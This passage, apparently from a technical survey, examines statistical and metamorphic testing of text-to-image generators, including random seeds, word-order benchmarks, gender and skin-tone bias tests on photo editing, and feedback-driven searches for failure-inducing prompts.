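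A statistical metamorphic relation connects two distributions of outputs rather than two single outputs, so the tester runs both inputs many times. For example, a program might draw random waiting times with an average chosen by the user. Doubling the average should double the times, but a single draw of 3 minutes before the change and 2 minutes after it doesn't show that the program is faulty. The tester therefore draws 1,000 times with an average of 5 minutes and doubles each result, draws another 1,000 times with an average of 10 minutes, and uses a hypothesis test to check whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same distribution.

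If sin(12) and sin(π − 12) clearly differ, the program certainly has a bug, but a statistical violation only makes a bug likely. The tester chooses in advance what rate of false violations to accept.

Rehman and Izurieta (2025), in *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems*, applied the idea to classifiers that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different classifiers. They therefore trained several classifiers for each side of a relation and compared the two groups of results statistically. With seven relations, they caught 85.71% of the faults they had planted in the code.

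Testing a trained image generator this way takes much less time because the randomness enters when it generates an image. Another sample requires only one more image, whereas the StackGAN-v2 study would have needed another 33 hours of training.

### What a shared seed fixes

A tester can use the same random seed for both prompts so that both pictures start from identical noise. This removes one difference between them. It also usually lets anyone with the same software and settings reproduce a failure, which helps the developer fix it.

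If the errors for the two prompts have a correlation of r when they share a seed, and both prompts have error rate e, the share of pairs with exactly one wrong picture is

2e(1 − e)(1 − r)

With e = 20%, chance alone makes 32% of pairs disagree when r = 0 and 16% when r = 0.5. The tester therefore needs fewer pairs to see a real effect when r is higher.

However, the same-prompt control does not work with a shared seed. The same prompt and seed produce the same picture, so the control group shows no disagreement and every change in the mutated group looks like an effect of the mutation. Using different seeds for the control but shared seeds for the mutated pairs is also wrong, because in the example a harmless mutation would appear to cut disagreement from 32% to 16%. A tester who shares seeds should either use a harmless rewording as the control, with seeds shared in the same way, or count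 losses and gains as above.

The larger problem is that one seed gives only one sample. If the man disappears when the dog is added to the prompt, the generator may tend to omit men when it draws dogs, or any change of wording might have disrupted the image generated from that particular noise. Telling these explanations apart requires testing more seeds.

A program may not be repeatable even with a fixed seed. Rehman and Izurieta note that parallel calculations on graphics processors can give different results from run to run, and that some functions in PyTorch, a common library for neural networks, have no deterministic version. Their examples come from training, but image generators use the same kind of hardware and libraries. Many commercial services also don't let the user set a seed.

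### Lucky and unlucky starting noise

Some seeds are better than others. Grimal, Le Borgne and colleagues measured this in *TIAM* on six systems, all now old: Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, each with and without an add-on that strengthens neglected objects, plus an unCLIP model and DeepFloyd IF. They took 24 everyday objects and wrote a prompt like "a photo of a car and an elephant" for every ordered pair (24 × 23 = 552 prompts). Each system generated an image for every prompt with each of the same 64 seeds, and an object detector checked whether both objects were present.

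The systems drew single objects correctly at least 95% of the time, but pairs only 41% to 65% of the time. When Grimal and colleagues averaged the results for each seed, the seeds of a single system differed more from one another than the systems' averages did. Chance variation between individual pictures can't explain this, because if all seeds were equally good, a seed's average over 552 prompts would typically differ from the system's average by only about 2 points.

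Good seeds differed from one system to another, so a tester can't publish a single list of seeds that is fair to every generator. Comparing generators on only one seed may favour whichever generator that seed suits.

Grimal and colleagues recommend 32 pictures per prompt for a stable overall score. But 32 pictures give only a rough estimate of the success rate for a single prompt. A measured rate of 60%, for example, has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

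The newer evidence is less direct because it concerns how well pictures can be reconstructed, not whether they match their prompts. In *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?*, Zeng, Hosoya and colleagues (2026) used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate pictures for 700 prompts from the same ten starting noises. They then tried to recover the starting noise from each picture and measured how well the recovered noise reproduced the picture.

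The prompt accounted for 38.9% of the variation in quality and the noise for only 0.56%. None of the ten noises was good or bad for every prompt. The remaining variation, about 60%, was not explained by either factor alone. Because the process is deterministic, most of it presumably came from how a particular prompt combined with a particular noise. For "a plant against a wall", one noise gave an almost exact reconstruction and another a complete failure.

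The two studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. Zeng and colleagues also cite later research in which some seeds systematically improved pictures with several objects. The effect of particular combinations of prompt and seed is a bigger problem for metamorphic testing. If these combinations matter as much for matching the prompt as they do for reconstruction, sharing a seed won't give two different prompts an equal chance of being matched, because the noise that suits the source prompt may not suit the follow-up.

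### Changing word order with and without changing meaning

Harmless rewordings serve as the control in SemVarEffect, a score that Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, designed to measure whether a generator responds to the meaning of word order. Each test has three sentences:

- **Anchor (Tₐ):** "A man in a purple shirt is carrying a brown suitcase."
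- **Meaning changed (Tᵥ):** "A man in a brown shirt is carrying a purple suitcase."
- **Meaning preserved (Tₚ):** "A brown suitcase is being carried by a man in a purple shirt."

The generator draws one picture from each sentence, giving Iₐ, Iᵥ and Iₚ. A vision-language judge then scores how well a picture matches a sentence. It gives up to 50 points for the objects and up to 50 for relevance to the prompt, which Zhu and colleagues treat as accuracy on relations. Dividing the total by 100 gives S(T, I), a score from 0 to 1. The judge also scores mismatched combinations, such as the anchor sentence with the picture from the changed sentence.

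The effect of changing the meaning is

γ₁ = |S(Tₐ, Iᵥ) − S(Tₐ, Iₐ)| + |S(Tᵥ, Iᵥ) − S(Tᵥ, Iₐ)|

The first term measures how much the fit to the anchor sentence changes when the new picture replaces the anchor picture. The second does the same for the changed sentence. The effect of rewording without changing the meaning is

γ₀ = |S(Tₐ, Iₚ) − S(Tₐ, Iₐ)| + |S(Tₚ, Iₚ) − S(Tₚ, Iₐ)|

and SemVarEffect is the difference, κ = γ₁ − γ₀. The sentences name the same objects, so a good generator earns the 50 object points every time, and each term in γ₁ can reach at most 0.5. A perfect generator would therefore have γ₁ close to 1 and γ₀ close to 0. Zhu and colleagues call a response meaningful if κ is above 0.5.

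One of their examples asks DALL-E 3 for a park, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge:

| Sentence | Anchor picture | Meaning-changed picture | Meaning-preserved picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few benches and many trees (anchor) | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Few trees and many benches (changed) | 0.60 | 0.60 | not needed |
| Many trees and few benches (preserved) | 0.94 | not needed | 0.95 |

The calculation is

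γ₁ = |0.65 − 0.93| + |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.28

γ₀ = |0.93 − 0.93| + |0.95 − 0.94| = 0.01

κ = 0.28 − 0.01 = 0.27

The three pictures match their own sentences with an average score of 0.83, but the picture for "few trees and many benches" fits that sentence no better than the anchor picture does. All of the 0.27 comes from the new picture fitting the old sentence less well. The generator did respond to the change, but not in the way the prompt described.

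The absolute values can also give a failure a high score. Another anchor sentence places a child on a swing higher than the children on a seesaw, and the changed sentence places the child lower. The picture generated from the changed sentence scored 0.25 for how well it matched that sentence, while the anchor picture scored 0.89 against the same sentence. The difference is in the wrong direction but still adds 0.64 to γ₁, and κ comes out at 0.39. Zhu and colleagues list this among the cases where the generator understood the change. If changes in the expected direction counted as positive and the rest as negative, γ₁ would have been −0.60.

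Subtracting γ₀ from γ₁ is still a good idea, because γ₁ alone would be above zero even for a generator that ignored word order. Two pictures of the same scene will get slightly different scores by chance, and taking absolute values makes every such difference positive. The subtraction removes roughly the amount due to chance, along with any effect of rewording itself.

But the control is poorly matched. The meaning-preserving sentences differ from the anchor by 31.65 edits on average and the meaning-changing ones by only 13.12, because preserving the meaning often requires moving whole phrases. A generator that reacts to surface wording will therefore have a larger γ₀ and a lower κ. Generating a second picture from the anchor sentence with a new seed would separate the effect of chance on γ₀ from that of rewording.

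### The scores of 13 generators

Zhu and colleagues built the SemVarBench benchmark from templates they extracted from 171 sentence pairs in an older dataset. They had GPT-3.5 fill in the templates, then swapped words according to fixed rules to produce the changed sentences. Language models, followed by 15 annotators and three experts, removed sentences that were incomplete, impossible to picture or too similar to tell apart, which left 11,454 sets of three sentences.

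The paper gives two sizes for the test set, 648 and 684, whose digits look transposed. It also gives two sizes for the training set, and each pair of training and test sizes adds up to 11,454, so it is unclear which is right. The paper uses the larger test size to count images (684 × 3 sentences × 13 generators = 26,676).

The four judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. The six best generators had these values of κ:

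| Generator | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideogram 2 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| CogView3-Plus | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Midjourney V6 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The other seven (Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, Stable Cascade, DeepFloyd IF, PixArt-alpha and Kolors) scored between −0.03 and 0.05. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, measurements with GPT-4o gave a γ₁ of 0.34 and a γ₀ of 0.33, so changing a prompt's meaning altered the pictures barely more than rewording it did. Without the control, 0.34 would have looked like a moderate response to the change in meaning.

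The judges largely agree on the order of the generators but not on the size of the scores. Claude's scores are about half of GPT-4o's for the top three generators. Three people also rated 20 sets from each of four generators, and their ratings produced scores of 0.19 for both Ideogram 2 and CogView3-Plus, 0.03 for DALL-E 3 and −0.12 for Midjourney. This supports ranking Ideogram 2 and CogView3-Plus at the top, though 20 sets are too few to say much about the others.

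The scores are low partly because Zhu and colleagues chose hard cases for the test set. They made images with generators such as DALL-E 3 and flagged those that scored below 0.7. The results therefore don't measure how often these generators fail on ordinary prompts, and some of the selected cases may have scored low by chance.

Relations between objects were the weakest area. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Ideogram 2 scored 0.07 on relations, 0.13 on comparisons such as taller and shorter, and 0.19 on attributes such as colour and material. Colour was by far the easiest for most of the better generators, and Ideogram 2 scored 0.37 on it. (According to the paper's text, many generators scored above 0.4 on colour, but none did in its table.) Ideogram 2 scored −0.02 on direction, as in "A boy jumps away from the fence and towards the river".

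### One picture per sentence

Each of these scores uses only one picture per sentence. Individual values of κ vary widely. Published examples range from −0.93 to 1.11, and the latter is above the theoretical maximum. If the standard deviation is about 0.4, which seems plausible, the margin of error is ±0.03 for an average over the whole test set and ±0.11 for an average over a category of 50. So the lead of Ideogram 2 and CogView3-Plus over Stable Diffusion 3 is probably real. The gap between attributes and relations is probably real too, because each covers several categories, but most differences between single categories could be due to chance.

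Zhu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion XL further, generated eight images for each prompt about direction, and calculated the scores on different sets of these images. In the four sets they report in detail, the same model's κ was 0.038, −0.053, 0.02 and −0.04. This 0.09 spread is as large as the difference between FLUX.1 and the weakest generators.

They interpret these results as evidence that the extra training taught the model a shortcut, because the average match between sentences and pictures rose while κ fell from 0.046. But the average match rose in four of the eight sets and fell in the other four, which could easily happen by chance, and the detailed results cover only the four where it rose. The original model was scored only once, so we don't know how much its score would vary if the test were repeated.

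Their small experiment on chasing is more convincing because it repeats each prompt 30 times. DALL-E 3 drew "a dog chasing a cat" correctly in 21 of 30 pictures, but "a cat chasing a dog" in only 4. Chance alone would produce a gap this large far less than once in a thousand times. With one picture per prompt, DALL-E 3 would have drawn the first correctly and the second incorrectly only about 61% of the time (0.70 × 0.87), so the test would often have missed the problem.

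The repeated runs also showed that CogView3-Plus often reversed the roles in a scene. It drew a dog chasing a cat in 8 of 30 pictures when prompted for that scene, and in 18 of 30 when prompted for a cat chasing a dog.

### When the service rewrites the prompt

Generating more pictures won't isolate the effect of a mutation if the image model never receives the tester's prompt. Some services, including DALL-E 3, have a language model rewrite each prompt before the image model receives it. The tester writes x₁ and x₂, which differ by one chosen change, but the image model gets g(x₁) and g(x₂), where g is the rewriting step, which the tester doesn't control.

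Using a language model to rewrite prompts before they reach the image model can distort a test in several ways. It might turn "a cat and a dog" into a tabby and a terrier on a sofa, but "a dog and a cat" into a puppy and a kitten in a garden with a bird. The comparison would then find an extra bird that has nothing to do with word order. Rewriting can also undo a mutation, for example by correcting a typo. The rewritten prompt may also leave out a man mentioned in the original, in which case the fault lies in the language model and the picture is correct for the prompt the image model received. If the rewriting is itself random, fixing the image model's seed doesn't make the test repeatable.

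The *MetaLogic* researchers tried to prevent prompt rewriting with a method from OpenAI's documentation. They put a passage before every prompt explaining that they needed to test very simple prompts, and ending "DO NOT add any detail, just use it AS-IS". This instruction does not disable the rewriting, and the researchers do not report checking whether the language model followed it. DALL-E 3 often drew several of an object when the prompt specified one, and the pictures alone don't show whether the image model or a rewritten prompt was responsible.

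Zhu and colleagues sent DALL-E 3 the sentence with no added detail and do not mention any step to stop the service from adding its own. This matters more for their test than for most, because the service's rewrite could easily change "a mouse chasing a cat" back to a cat chasing a mouse.

If a service returns the rewritten prompt with the picture, the tester can read both versions and discard pairs where the rewriting lost the intended change or introduced others. Otherwise, the test applies to the service as a whole, which is still reasonable to test because it is what customers use. A same-prompt control with fresh requests remains valid, since it captures the randomness of both the rewriting and the image generation. But the tester can't attribute a failure to the image model, or compare that model fairly with an open model that used the original prompt.

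## Testing for social bias with neutral prompts

Some image generators let users edit an uploaded photograph with a prompt. Someone who uploads a portrait of a woman and asks for "a person who is a pilot" expects to see the same woman as a pilot. If the picture shows a man, the edit is wrong, regardless of what share of real pilots are men.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *New Job, New Gender?*, turned this expectation into an automatic test called BiasPainter in January 2024. For a photograph x, a neutral prompt w and an editing system G, the relation is

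A(G(x, w)) ≈ A(x)

where A is the person's apparent gender, race or age. This compares an output with its own input, whereas a metamorphic relation normally connects the outputs for two inputs. It fits the definition if the original photograph counts as the result of an edit that changes nothing. The January version calls BiasPainter a metamorphic testing framework, but the final version of the paper, by Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), came out that October and calls it an evaluation framework.

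### From photograph to bias score

The researchers chose 54 photographs from VGGFace2, a public collection of faces. There are three for each combination of two genders, three races (white, Black and East Asian) and three age groups (young, middle-aged and elderly). They combined each photograph with 228 prompts, which makes 12,312 edits per system:

| Word list | Words | Prompt | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
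| Professions | 62 | a person who is a … | CEO, librarian |
| Activities | 39 | a person who is … | crying, knitting |
| Objects | 57 | a person with a … | book, cigar |
| Traits | 70 | a person who is … | brave, mean |

The researchers had ten annotators rate how relevant each word was to gender, race or age on a scale from 1 to 5, and dropped words that averaged above 3 to keep the prompts neutral. Some doubtful words remained, including "fisherman", "dress" and "childish". "Fisherman" was the profession that most often made one system change women into men, and "childish" was the trait that made four of the five systems draw people youngest. The meanings of the words could explain both results.

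Face++, a commercial face analysis service, estimates the gender and age of the person before and after the edit. For race, BiasPainter uses the lightness of the skin. It locates the face, removes the background, eyes and mouth, and averages the grey values of the remaining pixels. Each edit then gets three scores:

- Gender: +1 if a man becomes a woman, −1 if a woman becomes a man, and 0 otherwise
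- Age: (age after − age before) / 25
- Race: (grey value after − grey value before) / 20

Neighbouring age groups are roughly 25 years apart. White and Black people in the source photographs differed by 30 grey levels on average, and the researchers counted a difference of 20 levels as a clear change.

Suppose Face++ estimates that a man is 50 and his skin has a grey value of 110. After the edit to "a person who is a nurse", the picture shows a woman of about 40 with a grey value of 125. The scores are +1 for gender, −10/25 = −0.4 for age and 15/20 = +0.75 for race.

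A word's score is its average over all the photographs. If "nurse" turns 18 of the 27 men into women and 2 of the 27 women into men, its gender score is (18 − 2)/54 = 0.30. A system's score is the average of the absolute values of its word scores. A system tested only on "nurse" (0.30) and "pilot" (−0.40) would score 0.35.

Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the word score, so a system that swapped everybody's gender would break the relation in all 54 tests and still get a perfect score of 0. The score measures the direction of a stereotype, not how well the system preserves the person. A tester who cares about both should also report the share of edits that changed the gender, which is 20 of 54 in the example.

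The published gender scores also don't fit the formula. Only half of the photographs show men, so under the formula no word can score above 0.5, yet several score 1.0. All the gender scores in the table of top words are multiples of one ninth, which suggests that each comes from nine photographs of one gender. With so few photographs, a word can score high by chance. If a system turned men into women 15% of the time regardless of the prompt, about two of the 57 object words would still score 0.44 or more.

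### Results for five systems

The systems in the January version were Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, Midjourney and InstructPix2Pix, a research model for editing images. These results date from early 2024, and newer models have since replaced all five. The professions with the strongest effect on gender were:

| System | Men into women | Women into men |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | secretary 1.00, nurse 0.89, cleaner 0.78 | taxi driver −0.67, entrepreneur −0.56, CEO −0.56 |
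| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | nurse, receptionist and secretary 1.00 | soldier −1.00, pilot −0.78, president −0.67 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | nurse 0.89, receptionist 0.78, hairdresser 0.67 | electrician −1.00, CEO −1.00, president −0.89 |
| Midjourney | nurse 0.78, librarian 0.67, secretary 0.56 | pilot −1.00, president −0.89, lawyer −0.78 |
| InstructPix2Pix | estate agent 1.00, nurse 0.67, receptionist 0.33 | fisherman −0.78, engineer −0.67, scientist −0.56 |

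"Nurse" is near the top for every system, which chance can't plausibly explain. Other words also followed familiar stereotypes: cooking, knitting and sewing tended to turn men into women, while fighting and drinking did the reverse. Some large scores don't match a recognisable stereotype. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, "brave" turned men into women and made people 36 years older on average.

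The overall scores were 0.65 to 0.66 for the three versions of Stable Diffusion, 0.55 for Midjourney and 0.42 for InstructPix2Pix. They are hard to interpret. Stable Diffusion XL has a race score of 0.96 for traits, which can't be the average of the individual trait scores because none was above 0.80. The researchers may have averaged the scores of single edits instead, which would count random variation as bias.

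The ranking also depends on how much of the photograph each system keeps. A system that ignores the prompt and returns the photograph unchanged passes every test, and BiasPainter doesn't check that the edit took place. The researchers ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 at a denoising strength of 0.75, on a scale where 0 keeps the photograph and 1 replaces it with noise, which leaves a lot of room for the output to show a different person.

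A useful control would be to edit every photograph with only the prompt "a person". If that edit already makes faces younger and lighter, the tester can subtract this effect to see what "nurse" or "pilot" adds.

The January version also reports that 100% of the test cases triggered bias. This figure means little without a stated threshold, because almost any edit will change the estimated age or grey value at least slightly. The final version omits the claim and adds DALL-E 2, which has an overall score of 0.55.

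### The human check and the mitigation trial

To validate the measurements, two annotators looked at 120 pairs of photographs and edits, 40 for each attribute. They judged whether the person had become older or younger, had changed gender, or had lighter or darker skin. BiasPainter's results matched their judgments for 109 of the 120 pairs (90.8%). The paper's final version describes a larger check, with five annotators and 300 pairs, but gives the same percentage. No whole number of pairs out of 300 rounds to 90.8%, so the figure probably comes from the smaller check.

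The age and skin-tone pairs were easy to judge because the researchers picked only edits that scored beyond ±1 or within ±0.2, which left out intermediate changes such as a 15-year difference in age. They compare their 90.8% with the 40% accuracy on race that an earlier tool achieved, but their annotators only had to say whether skin had become lighter or darker, which is much easier than judging what race a person appears to be.

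The researchers then tried a simple remedy. For each system they took six of the most biased professions, two per attribute, and added an instruction to keep the same gender, race and age as in the input image. The average size of the scores fell in every system:

| System | Original prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
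| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Midjourney | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 1.08 | 0.85 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the instruction reduces the bias but is far from eliminating it. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, "nurse" still scored 1.00 with the instruction. The instruction's effect may also be smaller than the drop in scores, because they selected these words for their extreme scores, and extreme scores usually shrink on a second run even if nothing has changed. Running the original prompts again would have shown how much of the drop was due to the instruction.

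### Can software read gender and race from a face?

BiasPainter probably measures gender best of the three attributes, at least if the tester accepts only two categories. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that gender is a broad spectrum and is difficult to identify accurately from a picture alone. In response to the concern that classifiers may be unreliable, they cite their human check and their use of a commercial service. In a separate check, ten annotators accepted the gender Face++ assigned for all 54 photographs they saw, though these were real photographs, not edited images.

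Independent evidence on detecting gender in generated images is fairly reassuring. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven automatic detectors with human labels for 6,000 images. Face++ overestimated the gender bias of Stable Diffusion XL by 2.1% and underestimated that of Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 by 5.9%. A detector that used CLIP and discarded uncertain images overestimated Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0's bias by 27%. People couldn't tell the gender in 12.5% of the images, often because the image showed no face or more than one person.

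A low average error doesn't rule out errors that depend on the prompt. If a classifier associates hard hats with men, it may misread a woman in a hard hat as a man, which would make "electrician" look more biased than it is. To check this, a tester would need human labels for the images generated from each high-scoring word.

Race is a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues say it is hard to determine accurately, so they use a significant change in skin tone instead "to make it simple". But two people of the same race can differ a lot in skin tone, and the same face looks darker in a dim room. In *INFELM*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a method that extracts and matches skin colours put most of a varied set of faces on the same step of a ten-step scale, partly because of the lighting. They also object that averaging pixels makes skin tones harder to tell apart.

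Lighting, which Wang and colleagues don't address, could easily explain some of BiasPainter's largest scores. With InstructPix2Pix, "bartender" had a race score of −2.18, meaning faces became about 44 grey levels darker. That is more than the average difference of 30 levels between the white and Black people in the source photographs. "Lamp" darkened faces by 41 levels. The dim light of a bar or a room with a single lamp seems a more likely cause than a racial stereotype.

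### Should a neutral prompt leave the person unchanged?

No measurement can settle whether a change of gender or age is a fault. One objection to calling it a fault is that the generator only reflects reality, since most nurses are women. Wang and colleagues reply that the real imbalance may itself result from unfairness, and that a model may exaggerate it. Lyu and colleagues cite a Bloomberg example in which about 3% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures of judges showed women, although 34% of US judges are women.

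The objection fails for edited photographs because the user has already specified the person, so the makeup of the profession is irrelevant. A male nurse who uploads his portrait doesn't want the edited version to show a woman just because most of his colleagues are women.

The correct output is harder to define when the generator works from text alone, because "a nurse" leaves the gender open. A tester might want women in half of the pictures, in the same share as in the profession, or in some other proportion. The 3% for judges fails both of the first two standards, but a generator that drew women in 34% of its pictures of judges would match the profession and fall short of half.

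Some changes to a person's appearance are also reasonable for particular words. "Childish" may call for a younger face, and a user who asks for makeup may not mind a lighter complexion. In response to concerns about their choice of words and photographs, Wang and colleagues say that others can add their own. Bias-Guided Prompt Search goes further by automatically searching for prompts that reveal bias.

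### Newer editing systems

The problem persists. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit. They used 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven races, two genders and six age groups, and 20 prompts about occupations and vulnerable situations. Two vision-language models scored each of the 5,040 edits. Unlike BiasPainter, this test also scores whether the system carried out the edit, so a system can't do well just by returning the original portrait.

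Depending on the system, 62% to 71% of the edits lightened the skin. The share was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for white people. Apparent race changed much less often, in 14% of the edits of Indian people and 1% of the edits of white people. A test that treats lighter skin as a change of race would greatly overstate how often apparent race changes.

The judges also seem to exaggerate the lightening. On a scale where 3 means no change, they gave the three systems averages of 3.46 to 3.64 on a sample of 500 edits, while people gave the same edits averages of 3.18 to 3.22. People saw about a third as much lightening, though they confirmed that it differed between races.

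Seo and colleagues tried a more detailed remedy than BiasPainter's, adding a description of the person's skin, hair and facial features to the prompt. They report that this lowered FLUX.2-dev's race-change score by 1.48 points for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.06 for white people. The reported reductions average 0.87 points over the seven races, but the original average was only 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1, so it could have fallen by at most 0.62 points. The descriptions may still have reduced the changes in race. With them, the systems also carried out the requested edits less fully.

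*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) also separates requested edits from unrequested changes. Most models carried out most types of edit about equally well across genders and skin tones, but they made more unrequested changes to images of men, especially dark-skinned men.

### Stable output can be stably biased

A tester without photographs might instead try a sameness relation, such as that a nurse should look the same in a hospital and in a park. In August 2026, *ContextBias* reported how four generators (FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image) depict 92 occupations in 66,240 pictures. The prompts gave no setting, a setting that suited the job, or an unrelated one. Paraphrasing the prompt or substituting another place or activity made no statistically significant difference for 93.3% of the combinations of occupation and visual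 label.

That figure suggests the associations are more stable than the evidence shows. The average label appeared in only 1.2% of the pictures, and statistical tests can hardly detect changes in labels that rare. The camera labels, which varied most, were also much more common, at 23.5%.

The common gender labels are more convincing. All four generators drew nurses as women in 99% of pictures, and the share varied by no more than 5 percentage points across the three kinds of setting. Carpenters were men in 97% to 100% of pictures.

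A test that expects two pictures of a nurse to show the same gender favors a generator that almost always draws the same one. As with "a cat or a dog", two correct pictures can differ. A generator that draws women 99% of the time passes 98% of the tests, while one that draws men and women equally often fails half of them. Comparing the share of women across many pictures of nurses in a hospital and in a park no longer penalizes the balanced generator, but the unbalanced one still passes because it draws 99% women in both settings.

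A consistency test therefore can't show whether the output is correct. To call the 99% wrong, the tester needs a standard for what the share should be, and comparing the generator's own pictures can't supply one. *ContextBias* similarly notes that its measurements don't distinguish a harmful stereotype from a genuine feature of the job. For example, bakers wore aprons just as consistently across settings, and few people would object to that.

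BiasPainter can detect the stable bias because 27 of its 54 photographs show men. A system that turns everyone into a woman when the prompt is for a nurse fails on those 27, but it would pass every test if all the photographs showed women.

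## Searching for failures with feedback

ACTesting chooses each mutation without looking at the results of earlier ones. But if adding a dog to the motorcycle prompt makes the man disappear from some of the pictures, that prompt is a promising place to try the next mutation. A tester who follows up such leads is running a search:

```
pool = source prompts, each with a score
repeat until the image budget runs out:
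    pick a prompt from the pool, favouring high scores
    mutate it
    generate n images from the new prompt, with new seeds
    score = share of the n images that the checker rejects
    if the score beats the lowest score in the pool:
        replace that lowest-scoring prompt with the new one
test the best prompts again with new seeds
```

Suppose the man is missing from 1 in 20 pictures for the source prompt and from 3 in 20 with the dog, so the search keeps the dog. Adding a bicycle raises the rate to 8 in 20, so the search keeps the bicycle too. Replacing the dog with a cat lowers the rate to 1 in 20, and the search soon drops that version.

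The score can come from a classifier, a vision-language judge or a person, and it doesn't have to measure errors. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes a search for prompts that make two generators produce different results. The search keeps one bank of prompts that do this and another of prompts that don't. A language model describes what sets the first bank apart, and new prompts based on that description go into the banks for the next round.

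A search like this beats random prompts only if prompts close to a failure tend to score higher than others. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), which uses search to uncover hidden associations in generators, similarly argues that because the search improves its candidates step by step, it has to be able to reach the target through small changes in meaning. With one picture per prompt, every score is 0 or 1, which gives the search little indication of which prompts are closer to a failure.

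Generating only a few pictures per prompt also makes the prompts that the search selects appear to fail more often than they really do. Suppose 1,000 prompts each fail 10% of the time, and the tester generates four pictures from each. About four of the prompts will fail in at least three of their four pictures by chance, and the search will keep those. The last line of the pseudocode matters for this reason.

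### Making the cat disappear

SAGE is an early search of this kind. Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, ran it on generators that are now old, including Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd IF, and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2024. Each prompt starts with "A photo of a" and one of 20 common objects, such as a cat. The score is a sum over several image classifiers and an object detector:

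Σ (1 − 2Pᵢ)

where Pᵢ is model i's confidence that the picture shows a cat. A model that is certain of the cat contributes −1, and one that is certain there is no cat contributes +1.

SAGE adds up to ten words to the prompt, one at a time. At each step, a language model proposes at least 100 possible next words. SAGE then uses the generator's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the score, to construct an artificial word that makes the cat disappear. It adds the proposed word closest to the artificial one. Computing the gradients requires access to the generator's internals, which rules out most commercial services.

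Some of the failures depend on a single word. Stable Diffusion 2.1 usually got "A photo of a cat and fish" right, but 97% of its pictures of "a cat fighting fish" had no cat, because the model drew the kind of fish called a fighting fish. The failure rate was 66% for "a cat chasing dogs" and 29% for "a cat playing with dogs".

SAGE also searches the starting noise, separately from the prompt. For example, it keeps the prompt "A photo of a cat" fixed and shifts the noise slightly until the cat is distorted or missing. Liu and colleagues found regions of noise in which every sample produced a similarly distorted picture.

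Liu and colleagues counted a prompt search as successful if more than 10% of the pictures from the final prompt were wrong. By human judgment, 59.8% of SAGE's searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1 succeeded, compared with 6.4% for a greedy search that tried 100 proposed words and added the one with the worst classifier score. For DeepFloyd IF, the figures were 52.1% and 3.5%. SAGE takes up to 100 steps per word, so the two methods may have used similar numbers of pictures. But the greedy search used only one kind of classifier, while SAGE used the whole set, so part of the gap may be due to better scoring. They tried random sampling only for artificial words, where it never succeeded, and not for ordinary prompts.

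### When the search fools the checker

If the classifiers fail to recognise a good picture of a cat, it gets the same high score as a picture with no cat, so the search moves towards whichever is easier to find. In a trial of 40 searches with Liu and colleagues' first set of classifiers, people confirmed only 32.5% of the failures, and the rest were mistakes by the classifiers. The confirmed share rose to 77.5% after the researchers added a classifier that unusual textures can't mislead, because it was trained on pictures reduced to their edges.

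A search guided by the checker's feedback favors pictures that the checker misjudges, so it finds the checker's mistakes more often than random testing does. A tester who corrects the search's results using a false-alarm rate measured on ordinary pictures will therefore underestimate the false alarms.

*Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (2024) uses nearly the same loop to find these mistakes on purpose. Its genetic algorithm favours prompts whose pictures a classifier gets wrong, while a second score from CLIP keeps the pictures close to a description such as "a photo of a cat". The only real difference from testing a generator is that the mistakes are attributed to the classifier instead of the generator.

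The best protection is to search with one checker, confirm the results with another, and have people review a sample of the confirmed failures. The second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, which is presumably why the edge classifier worked so well.

### The smallest prompt that fails

When a long prompt fails, the failure alone doesn't show which part caused it. If a generator gets "a small wooden table at night" wrong, the problem could be the table, the wood, the size, the night or some combination. The most informative prompt is one that fails although every shorter version of it passes.

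Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Atlas*, look for such prompts by starting with single objects and adding attributes. They presented their tool, FailureAtlas, at the CVPR conference in June 2026. Its vocabulary has 758 objects and 437 attributes, covering categories such as colour, material, action, weather and style. A language model proposed many of these words, and the rest came from existing collections of captions and prompts. A language model also marks which pairs make sense.

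The prompts form a tree. The first layer contains objects alone ("dog"), the second adds one attribute ("jumping dog") and the third adds another. A prompt can have only one attribute from each category, so no prompt describes a dog as both big and small. The three layers contain about 7.36 million possible prompts.

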